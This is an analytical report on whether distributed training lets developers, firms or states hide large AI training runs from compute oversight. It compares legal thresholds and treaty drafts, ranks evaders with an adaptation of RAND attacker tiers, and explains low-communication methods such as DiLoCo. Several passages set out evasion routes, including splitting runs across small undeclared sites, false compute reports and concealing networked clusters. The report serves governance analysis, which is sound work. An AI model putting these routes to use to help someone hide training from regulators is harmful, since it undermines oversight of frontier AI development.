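# Which actors could use distributed training to evade compute oversight: attacker-capability tiers applied to hidden AI training

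## What does compute oversight watch, and what counts as evading it?

Compute oversight is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power needed to develop it. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the calculations they perform. Regulators became interested in compute because nobody can reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained, and because algorithms spread easily, whereas chips are physical objects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies three properties that make compute a workable target for regulation. It is detectable, because training requires physical facilities that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. It is quantifiable, because the number of operations in a training run can be measured and is a rough proxy for what the resulting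 model can do.

Distributed training may make AI training harder to detect because it spreads one training run over several sites, each smaller and less conspicuous than the single huge data centre where companies have usually trained frontier models, the most capable models of their time. How much this helps a developer evade oversight depends on what the overseer monitors, which differs considerably across existing and proposed rules.

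### Why large training runs are hard to hide

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, and the total FLOP this takes measures the size of the training run. Several rules use both total FLOP and chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

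Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an "H100-equivalent" as the computing power of one H100, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them, running at half that speed, would take a little over three weeks.

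Developers have kept those thousands of chips side by side in a linked group, called a cluster, because the chips must constantly pass results to one another during training. The links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the speed of an ordinary internet connection. Rahman adds that technicians can look after all the hardware in one place, and that a chip failure is less disruptive when the chips share memory.

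A cluster of that size is hard to hide. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and grid operators can see the load. The chip supply chain is also narrow, with factories in Taiwan making most of the world's AI chips, so governments can start counting chips there.

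Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They consider it unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are the judgements of people who want such a search to succeed, and nobody has measured detection rates. The ordering is still plausible, and it shows how dispersal could help a developer evade oversight, by moving chips out of sites that outsiders can detect and into smaller ones that they probably can't.

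### Duties on models, registers of clusters, and a treaty with inspectors

Most of the rules that legislators have enacted use a compute threshold, a training total above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must assess and mitigate that risk. Commission guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate language or images counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. As Rahman describes it, the law requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train above that total, and it forbids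 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Cluster registration is a duty to declare any linked group of AI chips above a stated size, whatever the owner does with it. The United States briefly had such a duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision used. The order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

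A treaty with active inspection would go much further than either. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI because they believe that building it with present methods would probably kill everyone. In the draft, by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which many published models already exceed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to register these clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give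 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

The draft's limits on cluster size and training compute are designed to work together. An undeclared cluster just under the size limit, with about sixteen H100s using a faster 8-bit number format at half their peak speed, would enter the monitored range (10^22 FLOP) in about a week but take about two years to reach the banned range (10^24 FLOP). These estimates hold only if each small cluster works alone.

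| Rule | Threshold | Who is covered | Duty | Status, October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, model duty | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Companies developing the models | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | Federal Register |
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster duty | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing the cluster | Report existence, location and computing power | Revoked January 2025 | Federal Register |
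| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Providers of general-purpose models | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risk | In force; threshold unchanged in the text as of 27 July 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers of the models | Transparency and incident reporting | Enacted 2025 | Rahman |
| MIRI treaty draft, training limits | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval above 10^22 | Everyone within the member states | Stay below the ban; report and await approval in between | Proposal | Scher and colleagues |
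| MIRI treaty draft, cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Everyone within the member states | Keep the chips in declared, inspected facilities | Proposal | Scher and colleagues |

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target developers of frontier models. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

### Four ways past a rule

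People use "evasion" for several kinds of conduct, and some of them are perfectly legal.

A developer may stay below the threshold, wherever its chips are. Training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the European presumption is legal. Staying below the threshold also gets easier with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years. European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission amend the threshold and designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

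Structuring means splitting a workload into pieces that each stay below a reporting limit. The term comes from banking, where people break up a large cash deposit so that no single payment triggers a report. Whether it works in AI depends on what the rule counts. The EU AI Act counts the cumulative computation that went into a model, wherever it took place, so splitting a run between two data centres doesn't change the total. A rule that counts hardware by site is far easier to get around. Executive Order 14110 defined a reportable cluster, pending further regulation, as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". A company with two sites just under the limit would not have had to report either cluster.

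The same wording appeared in another part of the order, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The interim definition covered only models trained on a cluster in one data centre. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the veto of an earlier California bill in 2024, objected that people who dislike any such limit can see from it exactly how to stay under it, whether they divide a run into three pieces or a million. The essay also conceded that nobody then knew whether a run divided this way would work.

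The simplest way for a developer to evade oversight is to train above the reporting threshold, at any site, and either not report the run or report a false figure.

Hiding the hardware means concealing chips, or the fact that they work together, from an authority that is looking for them. Most people picture this when they hear of secret AI training, and it takes by far the most effort of the four. An actor can combine it with structuring. The MIRI draft forbids states to break up or conceal groups of chips to escape the cluster definition. It allows small stocks outside declared facilities only if their owners do not link them, rotate them between sites or use them for banned training. A split that was lawful under the American order would breach the treaty.

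### When does dispersing the chips help?

A developer can generally break the model-based laws now in force without moving any chips, because these laws rely on self-reporting. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider cannot easily claim to be surprised, because training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computation in advance, according to a recital of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. But the estimate of the computation in the notification is the provider's own, accompanied by an account of the method behind it, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified if it "becomes aware" of it, but the article gives it no means of finding such models.

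Ansari finds that no authority in Europe, the United States or Britain has a technical means of checking that a reported compute total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. Britain also has no compute threshold to enforce, since its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

In the strongest claim in the literature, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, concludes from a simulation that developers could exceed the thresholds of the EU Act, SB 53 and the treaty draft with hardware in clusters too small to register. That may well be right about how much training dispersed hardware could do, but it needs a qualification as a claim about evading the first two laws. Rahman's model assumes an authority that requires reports of both large models and large clusters, and that actively searches for undeclared sites. Of these measures, Europe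 and California have only the reporting duty for large models, so there is no cluster register to avoid. A developer there who was willing to lie about a dispersed run could instead lie about a run in one building, without the extra work of dispersing it.

Even where nobody has to register a large data centre, journalists, rival companies and intelligence agencies can see that it exists, and a regulator who knows that a company owns 50,000 chips can ask how they have been used. Dispersing the chips makes them harder to notice. But at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer may not need a site large enough to be noticed. A thousand H100s at half speed would reach that threshold in about eight months, and MIRI's own researchers are unsure whether anyone would find a cluster of that size. The same cluster would need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a developer in a hurry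 would need a much larger site, which would attract questions. Even then, the owner can say that the chips were used all year to answer customers' queries, and an outsider cannot disprove this with a satellite photograph.

Dispersing a training run can help a developer evade an authority that monitors clusters. The treaty draft relies on a banned run needing a cluster big enough to register, and a developer could get around this by linking many clusters that are each too small to register. To prevent this, the draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, a figure chosen because it is slower than the links between AI machines and faster than almost any home connection. It also counts any chips "networked to perform workloads together", at whatever speed. The draft therefore already makes a dispersed run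 across more than 16 H100-equivalents illegal.

But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that forbidding something does not make the ban enforceable. An inspector who found one small group of chips would see something the treaty allows people to own, and the owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition to make such networks more expensive. A violation would still be hard to prove, because the offence lies in the connection between sites and each site can look lawful on its own.

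The American order and the treaty draft fail in different ways when clusters are dispersed. The order's definition did not cover the dispersed clusters, so their owner had no need to hide them. The treaty's definition does cover them, so their owner has to keep the network secret from inspectors, informers and foreign intelligence services for as long as the run lasts. Drafters can fix the gap in the order with a better definition. Whether an owner can evade the treaty depends on their resources relative to those of the people searching, and so varies from one actor to another.

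### One operator or many owners

Writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" almost interchangeably. The Hyperdimensional essay, for example, defines decentralised training as one developer training across several of its data centres, but also uses the term for millions of people lending their home computers. Kryś and colleagues propose separating the two terms, a distinction that is essential for oversight.

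In their scheme, distributed training uses several physically distant pools of hardware under one central coordinator. Large companies already do this openly. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, although neither has published the distances involved. Companies spread training across sites because it is easier to get permission and electricity for several medium-sized sites than for one enormous one. Using several sites is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

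Decentralised training uses hardware contributed by many independent owners. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet using machines on different continents. It and similar models do worse on tests than conventionally trained models of the same size. Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear how much of this gap will last, because the projects mainly aimed to show that such training was possible. Both forms use low-communication training, in which sites work independently for many steps between exchanges of compressed updates.

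Kryś and colleagues' definition of decentralised training also rules out any central coordinator, and nobody has yet carried out a run that fully meets it. An organisation still assigns the work, or a server still combines the results, though some startups intend to remove both. Hardware ownership is the more useful dividing line for now because it already separates the runs that exist.

Whether a run is distributed or decentralised also determines what an inspector gains by finding a site. In a distributed run, one operator controls every site and can be ordered to stop. A contributor to a decentralised run may know nothing about the other contributors and have no power over them. In the peer-to-peer design that some projects are working towards, if one machine dropped out, the rest would reorganise themselves and carry on training.

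## How are attackers ranked in computer security, and does the ranking fit hidden AI training?

Computer security analysts usually sort attackers into levels of capability, because attackers range from hobbyists to foreign intelligence services, and a precaution that stops a hobbyist may do nothing against an intelligence service. An overseer trying to work out who could hide a training run faces much the same problem. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out a scale of attackers to help AI companies protect their models from theft.

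### Five levels of operational capacity

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Someone who copies them has the model without paying for the data, chips and research behind it. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and estimates that running the finished model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

Sella Nevo and five co-authors defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, to describe who might attempt such a theft. Each definition describes a team whose capability is the rough upper limit for that level.

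| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
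| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure without access, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
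| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, with infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The levels describe operations, so one organisation can work at several levels. A skilled hacker who sends the same malicious message to thousands of strangers is making an OC1 attempt. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of operations.

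The scale is also cumulative, so attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. Attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access, and RAND knew that a single scale would hide some of these differences. It accepted this so that companies and governments could compare threats on the same scale.

Insiders fit awkwardly on this scale. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and technical skill than a criminal syndicate, but RAND put both at OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, so at this level the scale ranks attackers by how much it costs to stop them.

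### From feasibility scores to defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. These include cracking passwords, bribing staff and a military takeover of the building. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was at each of the five levels, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

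A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation at that level could carry out the attack in practice. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only commonplace security, plus any particular defence the attack was aimed at. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Where a level covers very different actors, as OC3 does, the score is for the actor best at that attack.

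RAND used these scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations at the matching operational capacity. Initially, RAND added the defence against each attack at the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could leave out the defences against those eight. RAND then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to add redundancy. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable with existing technology.

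The scores are informed guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where there is less public evidence. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected attacks would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. Estimates of how well states could hide AI training will have the same bias.

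### A precedent for moving the scale

RAND has already applied its scale to a target other than model weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked who could steal the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 and redid the analysis that depended on what was being stolen.

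That work included a workshop in May 2025, where twenty experts judged which attacks were feasible at each level and whether the proposed defences were adequate. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The final list has 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier study. The six new ones include coaxing information out of employees in conversation and reading it over their shoulders. These two methods could hardly be used to steal a file of several terabytes, but they could reveal an important insight, which may fit into a few sentences.

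The same scale of spies and hackers works for stealing ideas and stealing files because both mean getting secret information out of an organisation, but hidden training is a different kind of activity.

The 2026 study also shows a limit of the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although a thief without them could sell it. Operational capacity measures whether a group can get the recipe but not whether the group can use it, which is the first thing to know about someone suspected of training a model in secret.

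### Where the analogy fails

A thief can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. An evader has to stay hidden for the whole run, so each extra month adds risk. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of success at each of ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If an evader faces a 10 per cent risk of discovery each month and needs ten months, the chance of finishing undiscovered is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Rahman likewise notes that the probability of detecting his simulated evaders accumulates as the operation continues. They could shorten the run by using more chips, but then they would have more sites to hide.

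Some skill at hiding carries over from hacking to hidden training. RAND notes that most "advanced persistent threats", highly capable intruders such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years. But these intruders mostly hide software on other people's machines, while an evader has to hide its own machines, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use. The evader's one advantage is that secrecy matters less once training ends, because someone can then copy the weights and move them elsewhere. An inspector who arrives a week later can punish the developer but may not be able to recover every copy.

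RAND's budgets are also a poor guide to how much hardware an actor has. An OC4 operation with $10 million and 100 people has $100,000 per person for the year, and salaries alone could use that up. A cluster of 16 H100s costs about $500,000 according to MIRI's treaty draft, so the whole OC3 budget would buy two clusters and leave nothing for wages. Even OC5's $1 billion budget is well short of the $3.8 billion in hardware that Rahman estimates for a training run at California's threshold with every site kept under the treaty's size limit.

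A state may still be able to afford such a run, because RAND's figures describe what an actor spends on one break-in, and a government that wanted a secret model would set a budget for that purpose. The figures also leave out much of what states have already spent. RAND warns that one more attack costs far less than developing the full capability, because a state can use the same software flaw in many operations. Chips are reusable too, but a chip that is busy with a training run cannot do anything else until the run pauses or ends. Knowing that an agency has a large stock of hacking tools therefore gives an overseer very little idea of how many chips it could spare for six months.

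Hidden training also needs different staff. The attack teams RAND describes know how to penetrate networks, recruit informants and enter buildings. A training run needs people who can prepare data, keep thousands of chips working together and notice when the model has stopped learning properly. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide relevant to frontier AI. That estimate covers people who could advance the field, and repeating a published recipe takes less talent. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work. Still, hacking skill alone does not equip a team of ten to train a model, and a criminal group that is good at intrusion may well find it easier to steal a finished one.

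The biggest reversal concerns insiders. A sympathetic employee inside the target company is so useful to a thief that RAND places insiders at OC3 despite their limited resources. For an evader, employees are a risk because any of them might reveal the hidden training. In this respect the evader resembles the company in RAND's study more than the attacker, because it has a secret to protect and the overseer is the outsider trying to uncover it.

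This suggests that RAND's security levels are a better guide to concealment than its attacker levels. A developer needs hardly any security to hide from a regulator that only reads the forms it receives, but would need something like SL4 or SL5 to hide from a major power's intelligence service, whose operations would rank as OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that, at the highest level, people working on the most sensitive insights could be vetted, restricted in their travel, barred from remote work and possibly housed on site. They also call for networks with no connection to the outside world. A run dispersed over the internet cannot meet that condition, because its sites have to keep exchanging updates.

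RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The parallel with hidden training is imperfect, since a spy who wants to steal a model usually knows which company to target, but one looking for a secret run may not know that there is anything to find. Even so, RAND's finding means that concealment depends on who is looking, and an actor may be well hidden from its own government but poorly hidden from a foreign one.

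Finally, the scale leaves out some of the most important candidates. RAND was ranking people who break into computer systems, so it had no reason to include a law-abiding company with tens of thousands of chips, a billionaire, or a group of volunteers who train a model together in public. Assigning such a company a level based on its budget would suggest that it also had the spies and legal cover of a state. The volunteers are even harder to place, because an analyst couldn't count the people and money behind a fully decentralised run as a single operation.

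### Four resources instead of one ladder

Researchers studying hidden AI development have generally used coarser divisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, looks for checks on chip use that would withstand "highly competent adversaries". It considers states that themselves control data centres and could blur the difference between training a model and running it. Rahman imagines a well-resourced AI developer and rates countermeasures against only two kinds of opponent, "state" and "non-state".

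Scher comes closer to a workable scheme. He considers three kinds of violator: covert state projects with strong security, established AI organisations that are known and generally law-abiding, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. These cannot be ranked on a single scale, because Scher describes the states as highly competent at security and the established organisations as highly competent at AI development, and neither competence includes the other. He also separates violators the authorities already know about from those they would have to discover. The authorities can ask a known company to accept inspectors, but they have to find a secret project before they can inspect it.

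A ladder works only if an actor on a higher rung has at least as much of everything that matters as an actor on a lower one. In hidden training this fails as soon as one compares a large AI firm with an ordinary intelligence operation. The firm has more chips and more people who can use them, and the intelligence agency is better at keeping secrets. Neither ranks above the other until someone specifies the run they are attempting and the authority they are hiding from. It is more useful to give each actor a profile of four resources:

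- **Hardware** is the number of suitable chips that the actor can keep on one run until it ends.
- **Staff** means people who can train a model and maintain the sites.
- **Money** covers what the actor can spend on the project, including replacements and delays.
- **Concealment** is the ability to keep the purchases, the sites, the people and the links between them from the authority that is looking.

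Hardware and money need separate entries because an actor can have one without the other. Members of a collective may lend chips to a project that could not afford to buy them, while export controls may prevent a rich buyer from getting chips. Money can usually make up for a shortage of staff or chips, but it is much less useful for secrecy because each purchase leaves a record. Rahman expects hardware purchases in the millions or billions of dollars to be easy to detect when private organisations make them in a market economy.

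The seven actor classes in the next table adapt RAND's scale to hidden training. RAND did not define these classes, and the entries are rough judgements about a typical member of each. The table keeps the OC labels where they help identify the kind of actor. The dollar figures beside them are RAND's budgets for a single cyber operation, not limits on what the actor could spend on training.

| Actor class (adaptation) | Hardware | Staff | Money | Concealment |
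|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals (OC1 and OC2) | A few chips, owned or rented | One person, who may or may not know how to train models | $1,000 to $10,000 on RAND's scale | Easy to overlook while the project is small |
| Organised groups (OC3) | None assumed; they would have to acquire it | About ten security professionals; training skill not assumed | Up to $1 million on RAND's scale | Practised at hiding online, less so at hiding equipment |
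| Startups and wealthy individuals (no OC level) | Can buy or rent chips on the open market | Can hire specialists, or already employ them | Varies widely | Weak: suppliers, investors and employees know about the project |
| Open training collectives (no OC level) | Lent by many independent owners | A small core of specialists and many contributors | Little under common control | Very weak if they recruit in public |
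| Large AI firms (no OC level) | Large stocks, mostly busy with other work | Many experienced specialists | Very large | Poor for sites, better for what the chips are doing; many potential informants |
| Ordinary state programmes (OC4) | Depends on the country's supply of chips | About 100 security and intelligence staff; model trainers must be added | Up to $10 million on RAND's scale | Strong at home, with legal cover and control over communications |
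| Top-priority state programmes (OC5) | Could draw on chips across the country | About 1,000 people on RAND's scale; can assign the country's best model trainers | Up to $1 billion on RAND's scale, and more if the government chooses | Strongest of all, but rival intelligence services will look hardest for it |

Actors can also combine their capabilities. A government that takes over an AI firm adds the firm's chips and engineers to its own skill at secrecy, so an overseer should assess the two together. The table covers only what an actor could do if it decided to, whereas RAND's scores also included willingness. A large firm may be able to conceal a run but decline to risk its business, and Kryś and colleagues are unsure how often anyone would try to split a run to avoid oversight.

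### The counterfactual test

Distributed training matters for an actor only if the actor can evade oversight with it but not without it. An actor that can hide a dispersed run might have evaded the same rule with all its chips in one building. Kryś and colleagues recommend a related approach for decentralised AI, judging it by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do.

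The test's answer can depend on the rule, the size of the training run and the authority looking for it, so anyone applying the test has to specify all three. "Without it" has to cover every other way of evading the rule, such as lying on a form. "Can" needs a cut-off because no evader is certain to succeed. In the example below, an actor counts as able if it has a better than even chance of finishing the run undiscovered.

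Imagine a company with 4,000 AI chips in a country that bans training runs above a certain size. Owners must declare any site with more than 1,000 chips, and inspectors check those sites closely enough to recognise a banned run. The authorities can spot undeclared sites of that size from their power use, but they learn of smaller ones only from informants. The company's planned run would take 100 days on all 4,000 chips in one place, and the model would be worthless to it after a year. These figures are invented.

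Without distributed training, the company fails. If it puts all the chips in one building, the inspectors find the run, whether or not the company declares the site. It could instead use only 1,000 chips at a single undeclared site, but the run would then take 400 days, which is too long.

With distributed training, the company can divide the chips among five sites of 800, each too small to need declaring. If the cost multiplier (how many times more computation a dispersed run needs to get the same result) is 1.5, the run now takes 150 days, or about five months. If the company has the staff and money to operate five sites, its success depends on keeping them hidden for that long. With a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody informs on the project, the company has a 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, chance of finishing undiscovered. Distributed training has then moved it from unable to able. If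 the monthly risk is 25 per cent, its chance falls to 24 per cent and it remains unable, even though the chips and software are the same.

If officials instead counted the chips at declared sites but never checked what they were computing, the company could train the model in one declared building and claim that the chips were serving customers. It wouldn't need to disperse the training to evade the rule, and doing so would only add 50 days and four more sites to manage.

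If the inspections instead stayed strict and the company had only 1,000 chips, it would need 400 days at one site, or 600 if it divided the chips among several buildings. It couldn't evade the rule either way because it would have too few chips.

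## How does training over ordinary internet connections work, and what does it lose?

The invented company in the last example had to do 1.5 times as much computation because it spread its training run over five sites. In practice, the multiplier depends on how often the sites exchange updates, how many sites there are and how large a model each can hold. The extra computation is small with a handful of sites and probably large with hundreds, but the estimates for runs across hundreds of sites are extrapolated from much smaller runs.

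### Why ordinary training exchanges data at every step

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a batch of text, and the "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. The chips then calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters, or weights, would affect the loss. A rule called an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly. This is one training step, and a large run can take more than 100,000 steps.

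In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes a different part of the batch. The groups average their gradients and apply the same update to every replica, so the replicas stay identical and the update matches what a single machine would have computed from the whole batch. But at every step, each group has to send and receive a value for every parameter, and all the groups have to wait for the slowest one.

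Training this way over a home internet connection would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer upload speed, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, a developer would have to limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

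### DiLoCo, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in 2023. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted an older technique in which separate workers train on their own data and occasionally average the results. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and most later methods of training over the internet build on it. One round goes as follows:

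1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, with an ordinary "inner" optimiser.
3. Each site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones to get the change: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average their changes over all M replicas: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

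Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after H steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. It has fallen by an average of 0.07, so simple averaging would set it to 0.93. The outer optimiser has momentum, so it moves the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

In DiLoCo, the sites exchange data once every H steps. With H = 1 and a basic optimiser at both levels, this is the same as data-parallel training. A larger H means fewer exchanges, but the replicas differ in between. This makes DiLoCo a different training process, and nobody could know in advance how good the resulting models would be.

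The original method cuts total traffic by a factor of H but still sends every parameter at once, so the connection is idle for most of each round and then carries a large burst. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes. They divided the model into fragments and sent them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, they would send one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. They let each site keep training while a fragment was in transit. They also rounded each value sent from 32 bits to four.

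### The traffic for a 72-billion-parameter model

Updates can be compressed much further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that an open collective trained over the internet, with H = 30. Each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per parameter. An uncompressed update uses 32 bits per parameter, about 146 times as many.

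The table shows how this changes the time one site spends uploading, assuming a run of 150,000 steps and a connection of 100 megabits per second. The times exclude downloads.

| Method | Data per exchange | Number of exchanges | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, every step | 288 gigabytes | 150,000 | 110 years |
| H = 30 | 288 gigabytes | 5,000 | 3.7 years |
| H = 30, compressed 146 times | 2 gigabytes | 5,000 | 9 days |

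Developers often send 16-bit values in ordinary training, which would halve the first two times. The run is practical on a connection like this only if it combines rare exchanges with heavy compression. The tenth of a second before data starts to arrive hardly matters when the upload takes more than two minutes.

Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on communication, so they were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. The 70 seconds doesn't fit the connection speeds they give, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds. Each site also had to download updates from 19 others, about 37 gigabytes in total, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. One possible explanation is that the sites had faster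 connections than reported. The compression figure is still sound because it follows from the method, but the 94.5 per cent is weak evidence of how much of the time a site could spend computing if it uploaded at 110 megabits per second.

In this design, each site downloads every other site's update separately, so its downloads grow with the number of sites. A central server that averaged the updates first would avoid this, but the run would then depend on that server.

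Without such heavy compression, DiLoCo needs a good business connection. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing at least half the time on a 405-billion-parameter model. Data-parallel training needed 126.5 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with H = 300 needed 0.7, about 180 times less but still seven times the speed in the table above. For Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues estimated that keeping chips computing 95 per cent of the time on models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would take 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 for data-parallel training. These simulations covered only the links between data centres, not those inside them.

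### How good are the models?

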